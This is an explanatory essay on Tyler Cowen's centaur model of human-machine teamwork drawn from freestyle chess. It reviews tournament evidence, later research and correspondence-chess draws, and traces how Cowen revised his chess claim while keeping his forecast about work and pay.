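# Centaur Teams: Tyler Cowen's Chess Model for Working with Advanced AI

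## Freestyle chess and the lesson Cowen drew from it

Freestyle chess is a form of chess in which players may take any help they like during the game, from computer programs, databases of past games or other people, as long as they move within the time limit. It grew up in the 2000s, when programs could already beat the best human players but people could still often improve on the programs' choices. The economist Tyler Cowen made it his model for the future of work in *Average Is Over* (2013), where he argued that people who cooperate well with intelligent machines would prosper and that many others would not. (The game now sold as freestyle chess, in which the pieces start on shuffled squares, is unrelated.)

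### Playing with an engine

A chess engine is a program that analyzes positions and chooses moves. It searches the possible continuations to a certain depth, scores the positions it reaches, and picks the move that leads to the best score. This makes engines very reliable in short tactical sequences. It also gave the engines of the 1990s and 2000s a weakness that players call the horizon effect, in which an engine misses a danger just one move beyond the depth it searched. People often miscalculate tactics, but a strong player can form a plan that takes twenty moves to work.

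Garry Kasparov, then world champion, lost a match to IBM's chess computer Deep Blue in 1997. In June 1998, in León, Spain, he played six games against the Bulgarian grandmaster Veselin Topalov in which each player could consult a chess engine on a PC. Kasparov called this format advanced chess. He had beaten Topalov 4–0 at ordinary rapid chess a month earlier, but the match with engines ended 3–3. Kasparov (2010), in *The Chess Master and the Computer*, explained the difference by saying that the engines had removed his advantage in tactics. He also admitted that the games were far from perfect, since the players had little time to consult their engines.

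Freestyle chess loosened the format by allowing teams and any outside help. Ingo Althöfer and Timo Klaustermeyer ran the first event, a tournament of very fast games, in August 2004. Eight larger tournaments followed between 2005 and 2008. They were named the PAL/CSS tournaments after their sponsor, the PAL Group of Abu Dhabi, and the German magazine *Computer-Schach und Spiele*, which ran them on an internet chess server. Players came to use the word "centaur" for a team of one or more humans and one or more machines in which a human makes the final decision.

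### The amateurs who won in 2005

The qualifier for the first PAL/CSS tournament drew 48 participants from 20 countries, according to ChessBase's *Hydra misses the quarter-finals of Freestyle tournament* (2005). Forty-three entries started the main event, including grandmasters with engines and two versions of Hydra, a chess supercomputer the sponsor was developing. An entry named ZackS won the qualifier with 6 points out of 7 and the main event with 6.5 out of 8, finishing a point ahead of the field both times.

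Spectators assumed that a grandmaster was behind ZackS, and some guessed Kasparov. After the final, ChessBase's *Dark horse ZackS wins Freestyle Chess Tournament* (2005) identified the team as two amateurs from New Hampshire, Steven Cramton and Zackary Stephen. They had beaten the Russian grandmaster Vladimir Dobrov and a colleague rated above 2600 by 2.5 to 1.5. Cramton's Elo rating, a number used to predict a player's results from past results, was 1685, and Stephen's was a little under 1400. Some of their opponents were rated about 1000 points higher, a gap at which the Elo formula gives the weaker side roughly one point in every 300 games.

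Cramton coached soccer at a preparatory school and Stephen was a database administrator with a master's degree in statistics. They described their method in ChessBase's *PAL / CSS report from the dark horse's mouth* (2005). They had three ordinary computers, one of them on loan from Cramton's father, and relied mainly on two engines, Shredder 8 and Fritz 8. In each position they chose candidate moves, usually three or fewer, based on their own experience or on matching engine recommendations. Each man then explored different lines. When one of them found something strong, they looked at it together and compared the engines' evaluations.

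The third game decided the final, as the other three were drawn. Stephen had prepared the opening in hundreds of test games, and his sixteenth move came from a game of correspondence chess, in which players have days for each move and games last months (its international federation permits engines). At that point he and Cramton had more time than they had started with, because the clock added seconds for every move, while Dobrov had used about six of his sixty minutes. At move 23 nearly every engine recommended a quiet pawn move. Cramton and Stephen considered it but moved their queen instead, because they thought Dobrov would have to misplace his own queen before he could advance in the center.

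Kasparov summarized the result in the formula that made freestyle chess famous outside the chess world. He wrote that "weak human + machine + better process" was superior to a strong computer alone, and even to a strong human with a machine and an inferior process.

That is a lot to conclude from one tournament, in which a single decisive game separated the finalists. Hydra's failure is also harder to interpret than Kasparov suggests in his essay. The smaller machine played without human help and finished 24th, but the larger one had human help and still finished 16th, and its operators blamed software they had installed two days before the start. The word "process" here also covers a good deal that most players would call chess knowledge. Cramton and Stephen were weak players at the board, but they were experienced in this kind of chess. They counted opening preparation and a close knowledge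 of how each engine judged particular kinds of position among their main strengths, and Stephen said he had played over 10,000 engine games on the server.

### The argument of *Average Is Over*

Cowen became New Jersey's youngest chess champion at 15 (New Statesman, 2013), and he devoted five of his book's twelve chapters to what we can learn about work from games. He starts with a claim about chess and moves to a claim about wages.

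In an interview that Farnam Street's *Average Is Over* reproduces, Cowen said that a practiced human with a computer will mostly beat a computer alone: "it's the team that's stronger than either one." The centaur advantage is the amount by which a team outperforms the better of its two parts working alone, and the rest of the argument depends on this amount being positive. In the book, Cowen went further and called the top freestyle games probably "the greatest heights chess has reached", in a passage that the blog New Savanna (2022) quotes. He added that no engine could confirm this, because the pair's strategies run deeper than an engine alone can evaluate.

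The 2005 results gave him some support. In ChessBase's *Scintillating chess in the PAL-CSS Freestyle tournament* (2005), the organizers' host pointed out that six of the eight quarter-finalists were titled players working with computers, and that a grandmaster with weaker hardware then outclassed the only unaided machine to get that far. But most of the field consisted of titled players and established computer teams, so six out of eight is weaker evidence than it seems.

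For the University at Buffalo's *Freestyle Chess Versus Computers Alone*, Kenneth Regan, a computer scientist who studies chess performance, compared 850 performances from the eight PAL/CSS tournaments with 849 by computers playing alone in the same years. He used a later engine, Stockfish 4, to evaluate the moves. Freestyle teams took 42 of the top 50 places when ranked by how often they chose Stockfish's top-rated move, but they did slightly worse than the computers when ranked by the average size of their errors. One reason may be that the computer matches with the smallest average errors allowed far more time than the freestyle events did. Regan had done an earlier version of the analysis in 2010, and Cowen saw similar rankings while he was writing. On this evidence, the centaur advantage in 2005–2008 was plausible but small, and it depended on the measure.

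Cowen argued that chess strength can be a handicap in a human partner, because very good players are too tempted to override the machine. He said in the same interview that the best freestyle players are "quite epistemically modest". They run two or three engines, look for the points where the programs give different answers, and probe there. In the book, he wrote that he should simply defer to Shredder in most positions. His best chances of correcting it were in complex strategic positions, in some endgames, in the opening, and when the program overvalued material. Even then, he could not always tell whether he was looking at one of these exceptions.

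Cowen thought the skill the human partner needed had changed over time. In a passage that the book index *Freestyle chess* reproduces, he wrote that in the late 1990s the partner had to be a top grandmaster, because the programs still had large strategic gaps to fill. By about 2004–2007, people who understood how the programs worked had the advantage. ZackS fits that account, although the queen move against Dobrov shows that the pair's skill included knowing when to reject the programs' advice.

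Farnam Street lists among the book's lessons that below some level of skill, adding a person makes the team worse than the machine alone. In economists' terms, the person's marginal product, the change in performance when they join the machine, can be negative.

Cowen then applied the pattern to work in general, calling freestyle chess a good metaphor for much of the future job market. He agreed with his interviewer that a patient might soon do better with a modest doctor who accepts the machine's diagnosis than with a brilliant but arrogant one. Chess is an unusually tidy basis for this analogy, however, and New Savanna objected that most tasks are open-ended, unlike a game with fixed rules.

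Cowen's conclusion about pay rests on the idea that gains from cheap machine intelligence go to whatever remains scarce. He counted skilled labor with unusual abilities as scarce, and unskilled labor and ordinary savings as plentiful. The opening chapter, excerpted on Barnes & Noble's *Average Is Over* page, sorts workers by whether their skills complement the computer. Prospects are "likely to be cheery" for those whose skills do, and Cowen advises the rest to "address that mismatch". According to The Daily Beast, the book describes a future in which 10 to 15 percent of Americans are extremely wealthy and most of the others have stagnant or falling wages, softened by cheap entertainment and education.

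Martin Ford, who wrote *Rise of the Robots*, questioned how many people could join the winning side. He pointed to a freestyle insider, quoted by Cowen, who described the very best players as "genetic freaks". If that is right, Ford argued, partnership with machines is no remedy for the mass of people whose routine jobs disappear. The objection doesn't refute Cowen's forecast, since he predicted a split and had not promised a remedy. It does count against later writers who took freestyle chess as good news for workers generally.

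In Cowen's model, the need for human partners eventually fades. The Daily Beast quotes his account of how machines enter a field. At first the program adds hardly anything. Later, experts have to work alongside it to fill its gaps, and after that the useful people are those who understand the program well and know a little about the field. Finally, "the humans aren't needed much at all", because the program is strong enough by itself. Chess was already moving that way when the book came out. In June 2007, a machine playing on its own finished first among 112 participants in the sixth PAL/CSS event and advanced to the finals, according to ChessBase's *Mission Control takes over in Freestyle Tournament* (2007). The high pay for complementing machines therefore comes in the middle stages, and the model doesn't specify how long those last.

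### Does chess strength matter to a centaur?

Cowen's claim about skill is the easiest of his chess claims to test, because many people have played both with and without engines. Krakowski, Luger and Raisch (2023), in *Artificial intelligence and the changing sources of competitive advantage*, identified 112 members of the international chess federation among the players in the official centaur and engine tournaments held up to 2017, and collected their conventional tournament games from 2000 onward. The players' average rating was slightly above 1800, about the federation's norm, while their engines averaged 3155.

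The researchers' main measure was the result of each game. As a second measure, they checked individual moves against Stockfish 10, an engine stronger than any the players could have used. They also gave each player a separate rating for skill with machines, based on earlier results in centaur or engine events.

| | Conventional | Centaur | Engine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who chooses the moves | The player | The player, consulting an engine | The engine |
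| Games in the main analysis | 4,929 | 905 | 122 |
| Share of games drawn | 39% | 54% | 77% |
| Link between the player's chess rating and results | Strong | None with wins, slight with fewer losses | None found |

In conventional games, a rating one standard deviation higher (183 points) raised the chance of winning by roughly 22 percent and cut the chance of losing by roughly 16 percent. The effect on winning disappeared when engines were involved. In centaur games, a higher rating still helped slightly in avoiding losses, but the coefficient was less than a quarter of its size in conventional games. Unusually bad moves fell to 0.16 times their conventional rate in centaur games and unusually good ones to 0.42 times, which helps to explain the draws. The engine's rating made no detectable difference, presumably because everyone could get a good engine cheaply.

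Skill with machines did matter. An increase of one standard deviation in this skill raised the chance of winning a centaur game by 7.6 percent and lowered the chance of losing an engine game by 8.4 percent. The skill was unrelated to chess strength in centaur chess and negatively related to it in engine chess. Krakowski and colleagues could trace the backgrounds of 12 of the 20 tournament winners. Ten had studied computer science, data science or software engineering and worked in those fields. Only six had an official chess rating, and their average was 1,994.

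This is good support for Cowen on skill, but it has weaknesses. The negative relation rests on 84 observations and misses the usual threshold for statistical significance (p = 0.063). The model also follows each player over time, so it shows whether people who gained rating points got better or worse at playing with machines, not whether a grandmaster does this better than an amateur. Strong players may also have stayed away, since the average rating in centaur events was 2,462 in 2005 and 1,928 in 2014, but the findings held when the researchers reran the analysis on 2005–2008 alone. In the engine games, the effect of human skill was no longer significant once they took the engine's rating into account, which they attribute to the sample shrinking to 74 games. Because the study compares centaurs only with other centaurs, it cannot show whether a centaur beats an engine that plays alone.

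A machine that plays "alone" still depends on human preparation. In the category that Krakowski and colleagues call engine chess, no human intervenes once the game has begun. Beforehand, a person selects the engine, tunes its settings and builds its database of openings, sometimes to exploit a particular opponent's program. The unaided machine that reached the 2005 quarter-finals was prepared in this way. Its owner, Djafar Baigi, told ChessBase that getting it up to speed had taken him many sleepless nights.

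Such an entry is not a centaur, since no human makes the final decision on any move. The sensible dividing line is the start of the game, because an engine that nobody can overrule after that point is playing alone, whoever prepared it. But with this definition, a contest between centaurs and engines measures only what people add during play. The centaur advantage can fall to zero while the person who tuned the winning engine still makes a difference to the result. Krakowski and colleagues searched at length for an explanation of how humans add value in engine tournaments and found none, possibly because the players keep their settings secret.

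## How the human's contribution to chess teams shrank

### Measuring what the human adds

What a person adds during play is the difference between two performances. Let V stand for performance on some fixed measure, such as the average score against the same opponents at the same time limit. Then:

- marginal product of the human = V(human + machine) − V(machine)
- centaur advantage = V(human + machine) − the larger of V(human) and V(machine)

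The two amounts differ only when the person is the stronger partner. A 1990s grandmaster who could beat a PC engine might improve that engine's results a great deal but gain little from it. By the time of the freestyle tournaments, the engine was nearly always the stronger partner, so from then on the two amounts are the same.

An invented example shows how that number can change sign. Suppose a game lasts 60 moves and the human overrides the engine on three of them. A correct override gains 0.10 pawns (engines score positions in pawns) and a wrong one loses 0.10. If the human is right 60 percent of the time, each override gains 0.6 × 0.10 − 0.4 × 0.10 = 0.02 pawns on average, and the team gains 0.06 pawns a game. Now suppose the same person, knowing as much chess as before, gets a stronger engine. It no longer makes the mistakes that were easy to correct, so only 30 percent of the overrides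 are right. Each override now loses 0.04 pawns on average, and the team loses 0.12 pawns a game.

If a right override gains as much as a wrong one loses, the human has to be right half the time to break even. But a stronger engine's mistakes tend to be smaller, so a right override probably gains less than a wrong one loses. If a right override gains 0.02 pawns and a wrong one loses 0.10, the human has to be right five times out of six to break even. At that stage, most people would do worse by trying to help than by never overriding the engine, which would give them a marginal product of about zero.

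### Four ways to help an engine

In the November 2013 Marginal Revolution post *What are humans still good for?*, Cowen listed four ways a human could still improve on an engine: pruning the search, finding where engines disagree, managing the clock, and exploiting knowledge of an opposing engine's opening book. He expected better engines to make all of these harder, except perhaps finding disagreements.

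Pruning helps because no engine can examine every continuation. A person who recognizes the promising lines can direct the search toward them. In *The Freestyle Battle 2014*, the correspondence grandmaster Arno Nickel (2014) describes a game from a tournament he directed. Black could win with a queen check, but the win depended on a rook sacrifice that paid off only about ten moves later. On a four-core PC, Stockfish took three minutes to find the check by itself. When the testers entered the check and the obvious moves after it, Stockfish showed the sacrifice in about half a minute. This kind of help loses value as engines get better at choosing which lines to search.

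The same position shows why players compare engines. Komodo took about seven minutes to rank the check first, and Houdini took 80. Erdogan Günes, playing Black, spent three and a half minutes on the move. He trusted engine scores that showed the check as no better than a draw, and simplified into an equal ending. Meanwhile, his opponent saw Komodo analyzing the check and noticed how strong the move was.

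Cowen thought this method might last because very strong programs can still disagree. But he expected players to have to look deeper and deeper to find serious disagreements, and to find it harder to decide which program to believe. Players had once known that a certain program misjudged blocked pawns or that another was better in endgames, but those flaws were disappearing. Nickel's report suggests that the engines also have to be of similar strength for this method to work. Comparing them had mattered less between 2007 and 2010, when Rybka dominated the others.

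A human can manage the clock by telling the program to stop calculating when a recapture is forced and save the time for a harder move. Better programs waste less time, so there is less to save. The human also uses time reading screens and entering moves. An engine playing alone avoids this delay and calculates throughout the opponent's turn. It can even gain time in the opening by playing stored moves instantly.

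Those stored moves are the opening book, and a person who knows the book can prepare a trap. A program can make this harder by varying its openings at random. A stronger engine is also more likely to survive a slightly bad position, so a trap has to gain a bigger advantage to be worth setting.

Longer time limits favor the human because this checking takes minutes. Cowen was responding to a discussion among computer chess players, some of whom thought that humans had stopped adding value at 90 minutes a game but still added it at a day per move. At 30 or 60 seconds a game, humans had added nothing for some time. An engine also searches deeper with more time, so the human helps only by finding lines that the engine would not have reached in the extra time.

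For their second event, in 2006, the PAL/CSS organizers cut the time limit from 60 minutes plus 15 seconds a move to 45 minutes plus 5 seconds. An unknown programmer, Vigi Varkey, won the main event with 7.5 points out of 8 by letting Rybka play without intervention, and four of the eight finalists were unaided engines, according to Nickel (2006), in *Freestyle tournament*. The organizers restored the longer limit for the third event, and ChessBase reported that none of the roughly 30 unaided engines reached the final. These results are what one would expect from Cowen's argument, but they come from only two tournaments, and Nickel thought that hardware, teamwork and preparation could also be decisive.

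### What Regan's comparison can support

The largest body of evidence on how much the human adds is Kenneth Regan's 2013 study for the University at Buffalo. Freestyle teams matched Stockfish's moves more often than computers did, but their average error was slightly worse. The full study has 4,374 data points, each covering at least 100 moves. In the comparison with computers from 2005–2008, freestyle entries took 8 of the top 10 places and 85 of the top 100 for matching moves.

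In Cowen's summary, human-machine pairs had played a "striking percentage" of the best or most accurate games ever. That fits the move-matching ranking much better than the error rankings, but move-matching partly measures similarity to Stockfish. A team that runs three engines and plays the move most of them recommend will probably agree with a fourth engine more often than any single engine does, whether or not it wins more games. Average error is closer to playing strength because it counts how much each departure from the best move worsens the position. A team that usually plays the standard move but badly damages its position with a few overrides would therefore do well on move-matching and worse on average error. The longer time limits in some of the computer matches could also explain the difference between the rankings, and Regan's figures can't distinguish the two explanations.

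Stockfish also rarely spent more than 20 seconds on a move, far less than the players had, so a good move counted as an error if seeing its merit took a deeper search. Regan compares this to using a net to measure the density of particles that are mostly smaller than its holes. The comparison is reasonable for overall quality, but this kind of measurement would miss the rare, deep corrections that a human might contribute.

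Finally, not every freestyle entry was a centaur. Nickel counted 24 participants, out of 146 in the second PAL/CSS event, who let their engines play the whole tournament, and another 25 who switched between engine-only and centaur play. Even ZackS, the amateur team that won in 2005, left its last game in the second event to the engine Shredder, according to *Brilliancy in computer assisted chess* (Nickel, 2006). Regan used the entire set of tournaments, so some of the performances he counted as freestyle came from engines playing alone.

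### Centaurs against unaided engines

An engine playing alone most likely won the second PAL/CSS event, but no report of the final confirms that nobody intervened. The winner was Zor_Champ, which ran on the Hydra supercomputer, and Vasik Rajlich came second as a centaur with his own program, Rybka. Before the final, Nickel grouped Hydra with the engine players, and his count of four unaided engines among the finalists is correct only if Hydra was one of them. The operators had also run a machine under the same name without human help in 2005. However, ChessBase's later summary described a "team" driven by Hydra, and many entrants changed modes during the event.

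A year later, however, the unaided machine Mission Control came sixth in the final, after finishing first in the main event of June 2007. Rajlich won the final together with his wife, the international master Iweta Rajlich (Nickel 2007, *Rajlich wins Sixth PAL/CSS Freestyle Tournament*).

The best direct measurement of the human's contribution comes from the Freestyle Battle of 2014, in which 30 invited players had 90 minutes each plus 15 seconds a move. Before every round, they could choose whether to play as a centaur or let an engine play alone. After 18 of the 29 rounds, centaurs had won 24 games against unaided engines, drawn 59 and lost 13. Their score of 53.5 to 42.5 corresponds to a lead of about 40 Elo points. The score is slightly less than two standard errors from even, so chance could account for the lead.

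The centaurs' lead depended heavily on playing White. Of their 24 wins, 20 came as White, and they scored about 65 percent as White and about 44 percent as Black. They also had White in 54 of the 96 games. With equal colors, their total would have been closer to 54 percent than to the 56 percent they achieved. Nickel concluded that their advantage came mainly from the opening and almost vanished when they gained nothing there. If so, most of the remaining human contribution in 2014 came in the opening, where preparation matters most.

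The centaurs' results also depended on the opponent. Thirty of the games were against a private engine called Cryptic, which two entrants from Abu Dhabi ran on machines with many more processor cores than most of the field had. The centaurs won 4 of those games, drew 22 and lost 4. Against the public engines, they won 20, drew 37 and lost 9.

In 2017, an engine entered as Zor won the Ultimate Challenge, a freestyle tournament with a $20,000 prize fund. The best centaur, Roland del Rio, finished third under the name Thomas A. Anderson. He was a titled correspondence player who had been fifth after 18 rounds in 2014, so Zor finished ahead of an experienced player. The final standings don't show how much of Zor's lead came from better hardware and how much from human mistakes. But the result is hard to reconcile with a large centaur advantage, and the 2014 results had already suggested that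 a strong enough machine could erase a small one.

### What AlphaZero's match did and did not test

AlphaZero, a program from the AI company DeepMind, learned chess in 2017 by playing against itself, starting with only the rules. It beat Stockfish in a 100-game match with 28 wins, 72 draws and no losses, according to *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017).

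AlphaZero beat Stockfish while searching about 80,000 positions a second, compared with Stockfish's roughly 70 million. A neural network, trained on games AlphaZero played against itself, estimated which moves were worth examining and how good the resulting positions were, so the search could concentrate on a few promising lines. This matters for centaurs because it is pruning, the first item on Cowen's list. The match is good evidence that a program can learn to prune well enough to outplay one of the best conventional engines.

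The match between AlphaZero and Stockfish is much weaker evidence about whether a human could still help, because neither side had a human partner. To measure what a human adds, someone would have to compare AlphaZero with and without a person, at a time limit that gave the person a chance to contribute. AlphaZero's score amounts to a lead of about 100 Elo points, more than twice the centaurs' lead over engines in 2014, but the engines and conditions differed too much to conclude that AlphaZero would have beaten a centaur using Stockfish. Both programs also had exactly one minute per move, so neither could save time for harder positions.

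In an interview in *Talking modern correspondence chess* (Nastasio, 2018), the former US correspondence champion Wolff Morrow said that AlphaZero might draw with him in a correspondence game but would not beat him. He also doubted that it would reach the semifinals of a leading engine tournament, or that engines of its type could catch up with the knowledge stored in correspondence databases. His doubt about catching up with the databases looks weak in hindsight, because Leela, an engine built on the same idea, soon became a standard tool for correspondence players. His claim that he would not lose is more believable, because players now rarely lose at correspondence chess.

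### Correspondence chess and the problem of draws

If time favors the human, the human contribution should last longest in correspondence chess, where players have days for each move. The game's international federation, ICCF (2025), prohibits players from asking another person for advice, except within a team.

Morrow said he plays out an engine's suggestions, goes back to look for alternatives, and makes the engine examine moves that neither he nor the engine had looked at. He keeps notes on the candidate moves, sorted by type of piece. In 2018, he was still using the computer he had bought ten years earlier. He said he did not always choose the move the engine scored highest.

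In *Artificial intelligence and correspondence chess* (2023), Jon Edwards, an American who won the 32nd world championship, gives an example of how this could win games. In one of his older games, the engines of the time favored castling, which led to an endgame with an extra pawn. Edwards saw that his opponent could block the position there and draw, so he moved his rook instead and reached a different endgame, which he won more than 50 moves later. The engines had not searched far enough to detect the difference.

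Edwards believes that neural-network engines have removed most such chances. He won the world title with only two wins, one of them due to a clerical error, whereas Hans Berliner won the fifth championship with twelve more wins than losses. In another game from his own final, Edwards spent dozens of moves maneuvering behind fixed pawns to make his opponent advance a single pawn. He thought he could force the pawn to advance again, but that would have taken more than 50 moves without a capture or a pawn move, and the rules allow a player to claim a draw after 50. He had to try something else, and the game was drawn.

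The next championship, which ended in August 2025, had no ordinary wins. Of its 136 games, 126 were draws, according to Tani (2025), in *Report of the Title Tournament Commissioner*. The other ten were wins by default, because the former champion A.S. Dronov had died during the event. The ten players who received those wins shared the title, having drawn all their other games. The remaining six finished half a point behind because they had drawn with Dronov. In the 34th final, 54 percent of the games had finished by August 2026, all of them draws, according to Tani (2026), in *Report of the Title Tournament Commissioner*. He has postponed the following final until 2027 in the hope of finding 17 qualified players who want to take part. Entries for the championship preliminaries, however, rose by about 23 percent in 2026.

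The federation has changed its rules in response. Since 2025, organizers may break ties by how well players predict their opponents' moves. Over an agreed stretch of the game, each player submits a conditional reply with every move and scores a point whenever the opponent plays the predicted move. This may reward studying an opponent's habits, but when both players use the same engine, many of the points will come from knowing what that engine recommends. ICCF (2026) introduced a world championship in chess 960, in which the pieces start on shuffled squares and most stored opening knowledge is useless. In most cases, it also now sends a dead player's unfinished games to adjudicators instead of automatically awarding wins to the opponents.

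The federation's rules for 2026 require every rated event to allow computers, and a proposal for a separate division without them failed to win majority support in its rules committee, according to ICCF's *Report of the Rules Director*. *Not all draws are the same* (Nickel, 2025) put the share of draws at around 98 percent in many correspondence events. A test tournament that began in November 2025 uses a scoring system, devised by the retired physicist Venceslav Rutar, that distinguishes between kinds of draws. A win scores 5–0, a draw with extra material 3–1 and an equal draw 2–2.

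All these draws would look the same whether the human still adds a little or now adds nothing. Chess is probably a draw with best play, and a player can be somewhat worse without losing. In the invented example above, the human made the weaker engine's play 0.06 pawns a game better and the stronger engine's 0.12 pawns worse. Against a careful opponent, both teams would usually draw, and so would someone who copied the engine's first choice on every move. A draw gives both players half a point, even if one spent a week finding the only safe defense and the other made no effort.

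The draws limit how much individual skill can matter. If some correspondence players added much more to their engines than others, they should win games against the weaker players, and in the finals they don't. But comparing centaurs with each other doesn't measure what they all add. If every finalist's judgment prevented one loss a year, the results table would not show it. To measure that, an unaided engine with the same hardware and the same days per move would have to play these people often enough for its losses to be counted, preferably from openings unbalanced enough that a small mistake loses the game.

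## How Cowen revised his view, and whether chess generalises

### From the flip point to AlphaZero

Cowen began to qualify his chess claim within months of publishing *Average Is Over*. The book had already said that engines might fairly soon be so good that adding a human would bring no advantage. In the November 2013 post on Marginal Revolution that lists four ways to help an engine, he wrote that chess might be approaching a "flip point", after which even the most talented people have a marginal product of zero or less. He believed the best teams were still better than unaided engines in about 2008, at 90 minutes a game, but 2013 or 2014 "may be another story."

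Cowen applied the same idea to other work. Someone might train to help a program read medical scans and add value for thirteen years, by correcting its mistakes or getting a doctor to take a closer look. Each year it would take this person longer to improve on the program, until they no longer could. In practice the job would probably end sooner, because a hospital has to pay for the worker's time, while a chess player's time is free as long as the clock allows it. If catching an error is worth $500 to the hospital and the worker costs $50 an hour, the job stops being worth paying for once finding an error takes more than ten hours, even if every correction is still right.

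In April 2017, Cowen asked Kasparov on his podcast, Conversations with Tyler, whether a human with a set of programs was still better than the strongest single program. "There's no doubt about it," Kasparov replied (transcript of *Garry Kasparov on AI, Chess, and the Future of Creativity*, 2017). Cowen was skeptical, and asked whether Rybka running on a cluster of computers would really lose many games to a person consulting Stockfish, Komodo and Rybka. Kasparov thought it would if the operator was good enough, and said he would "probably bet on the human plus machine."

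Cowen's example was easier for the human than it sounds. By 2017, Stockfish and Komodo were considerably stronger than Rybka, so the team might have won just by playing Stockfish's moves. Kasparov cited no recent results and relied on the "better process" formula he had drawn from the 2005 tournament.

That December, DeepMind published AlphaZero's results against Stockfish. Cowen quoted the paper's abstract in a post and concluded that "the human now adds absolutely nothing to man-machine chess-playing teams". McGeehin's *the human now adds absolutely nothing* reproduces the post. The match couldn't support such a strong claim, because neither program had a human partner. Cowen also dropped the distinction he had reported in 2013 between 90-minute games and correspondence chess.

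### Could people return as judges?

A year later, the political scientist Charles Murray asked Cowen on Twitter whether cooperation between people and machines in chess was over. Cowen answered in December 2018, in Marginal Revolution's *Is the age of man-machine cooperation over in chess?*, that for now it surely seemed to be. But he pointed out that there was only one AlphaZero. He expected similar programs to follow and sometimes disagree about the best move. A person could then run several, see where they disagreed and query them further. He thought a human might do this better than a machine.

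Cowen added that this had been the human's original role in advanced chess. He said people had chosen between engines or given some moves more engine time, but had not replaced the machine's judgment with their own. In his own book, however, he wrote that the human partner in the late 1990s had to be a top grandmaster who could fill the programs' strategic gaps. The winners in 2005 also rejected a move that nearly every engine recommended.

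The programs he was waiting for later arrived. Leela Chess Zero, an open-source engine built on AlphaZero's methods, appeared in 2018, and Stockfish began to score positions with a neural network in 2020. Leela examines far fewer positions than Stockfish and evaluates each with a much larger network, so the two engines have different strengths. Correspondence players can run both and spend days on a disagreement, which gives the judge Cowen described about as good an opportunity as possible.

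How much a judge adds depends on what the team would do without one. Let n be the number of serious disagreements in a game, h the share that the human resolves correctly, r the share that the best automatic rule resolves correctly, and g the average cost of a wrong choice in pawns. Then:

- gain from the human judge = n × (h − r) × g

The automatic rule can be as simple as always trusting the stronger engine, or giving both engines more time on disputed moves. Suppose the engines disagree four times a game, the human is right 60 percent of the time and the rule 50 percent, and a wrong choice loses 0.10 pawns. The human then adds 0.04 pawns a game. If the engines improve until a wrong choice loses only 0.02 pawns, the gain falls to 0.008, although the human judges as well as before. If the rule is also now right 65 percent of the time, the human makes the team slightly worse.

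Programs can take over part of this work. Stockfish's developers have trained its network partly on data from Leela, so Stockfish can learn some of what Leela judges better without a person choosing between them. Nothing in chess play suggests that human judges have become useful again. In the correspondence championship that ended in 2025, players could consult as many engines as they liked, and the only wins were by default. The draws could still hide a small human contribution, and the best direct comparison of centaurs with unaided engines, from 2014, predates both kinds of neural-network engine.

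Cowen generalised from his prediction, suggesting that automation may eliminate jobs only temporarily. That may be true of some occupations, but chess is not yet an example.

### What Cowen kept

Cowen returned to chess in March 2026 in *The Marginal Revolution*, a free online book about marginalism, the economic approach of analyzing choices in terms of one more unit of something. In the final chapter, Cowen (2026) argues that machine learning is pushing aside the economist's intuitive reasoning, and gives the example of a DeepMind program that plays chess without searching through sequences of moves. DeepMind trained it on 15 billion positions that Stockfish had graded. It reached a rating of 2895 in very fast games, making it competitive with the best humans but weaker than Stockfish.

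The chapter never mentions centaurs. In his examples, machines have replaced people, or people can no longer follow what the machine is doing. One model of asset prices uses 360,000 factors and has pricing errors 54.8 percent lower than a standard six-factor model. New Savanna's *Tyler Cowen has thrown in the towel* (2026) objected that Cowen had given up on understanding the world and was waiting for the machines to take over.

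Two passages nevertheless resemble his old account of chess. He writes that trading firms now prefer people with degrees in mathematics, computer science or physics to economists, because they can pick up the economics they need fairly quickly. In freestyle chess, people who understood the programs had gained on grandmasters in much the same way. He also reports that language models, which by then matched the accuracy of human crowds in forecasting tournaments, became more accurate when researchers showed them the median human forecast. Human input helps in this case, but the model makes the final forecast, so the arrangement isn't a centaur. Cowen doesn't connect either passage with chess teams.

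Cowen has withdrawn the claim that a practiced human with an engine beats the engine alone, but not the book's forecast about work, that the gains go to whatever remains scarce and that people whose skills complement the machines do well. In an interview recorded after the release of GPT-4, he discussed why initiative, charisma, taste and judgment may become more valuable when intelligence is abundant, according to the summary in Sana's *AI will change everything, just not all at once*. This is the same argument from scarcity, but in 2013 the skills he emphasized were patience with programs and a willingness to defer to them.

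In November 2026, he also posted *AIs vs. humans in economics papers* (Cowen, 2026), a long extract from *The Economist* about economics papers written by AI agents. According to the extract, an AI verifier found severe errors in 842 of 1,000 such papers, while a separate review found grave errors in one in ten papers accepted by leading journals, though the two exercises aren't directly comparable. The extract also cites an experiment in which AI made it cheaper to check a suspected flaw in a theory paper but did not reliably replace the human judgment needed to find it. These are *The Economist*'s findings, and they don't show whether Cowen thinks the human advantage will last. He has not said publicly how the reversal in chess affects his forecast about pay.

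One of the two claims can be true while the other is false, because a job market differs from a chess game. Hendrickson (2026), in *Is AI Taking All the Jobs?*, explains this with two growers. Betty can produce 10 carrots or 5 bananas, and Adam 8 carrots or 2 bananas. Betty is better at both, but Adam is still worth employing because her time is limited. She gives up only 2 carrots for each banana she grows, while Adam gives up 4. If each divides their time equally, they produce 9 carrots and 3.5 bananas between them. If Adam grows only carrots and Betty spends a tenth of her time on carrots and the rest on bananas, they still produce 9 carrots but now have 4.5 bananas.

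A chess game has only one task, so a person who is worse at it has nothing else to specialize in. Hendrickson's argument therefore gives Cowen a reason to keep his forecast about work after giving up the claim about chess. But it doesn't guarantee that Adam earns a good living, and his carrots are worth less the more cheaply people can copy Betty.

Early employment figures provide little evidence about this, because Cowen's forecast was mainly about pay, and pay can diverge while headcounts stay the same. In *AI and Employment*, Cowen's co-blogger Alex Tabarrok (2026) reported on a US Census Bureau survey from the winter of 2025–26, in which 95.7 percent of firms said AI had not changed their total employment over six months. The rest were almost evenly divided between increases and decreases.

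### How long does a centaur phase last?

Gwern Branwen, an independent writer on AI, thought that Cowen and Kasparov had drawn the wrong lesson from chess. In a 2018 comment, reposted on the forum LessWrong as *Gwern about centaurs* (avturchin, 2018), Gwern argued that engines were obviously going to keep improving until the human became a liability. Gwern added that the centaur era in chess had lasted "barely a decade", and would have been even shorter if researchers had not lost interest in computer chess after Deep Blue. In the repost's headline, avturchin went further than Gwern and wrote that there was no chance of any useful combination of human and machine lasting more than ten years.

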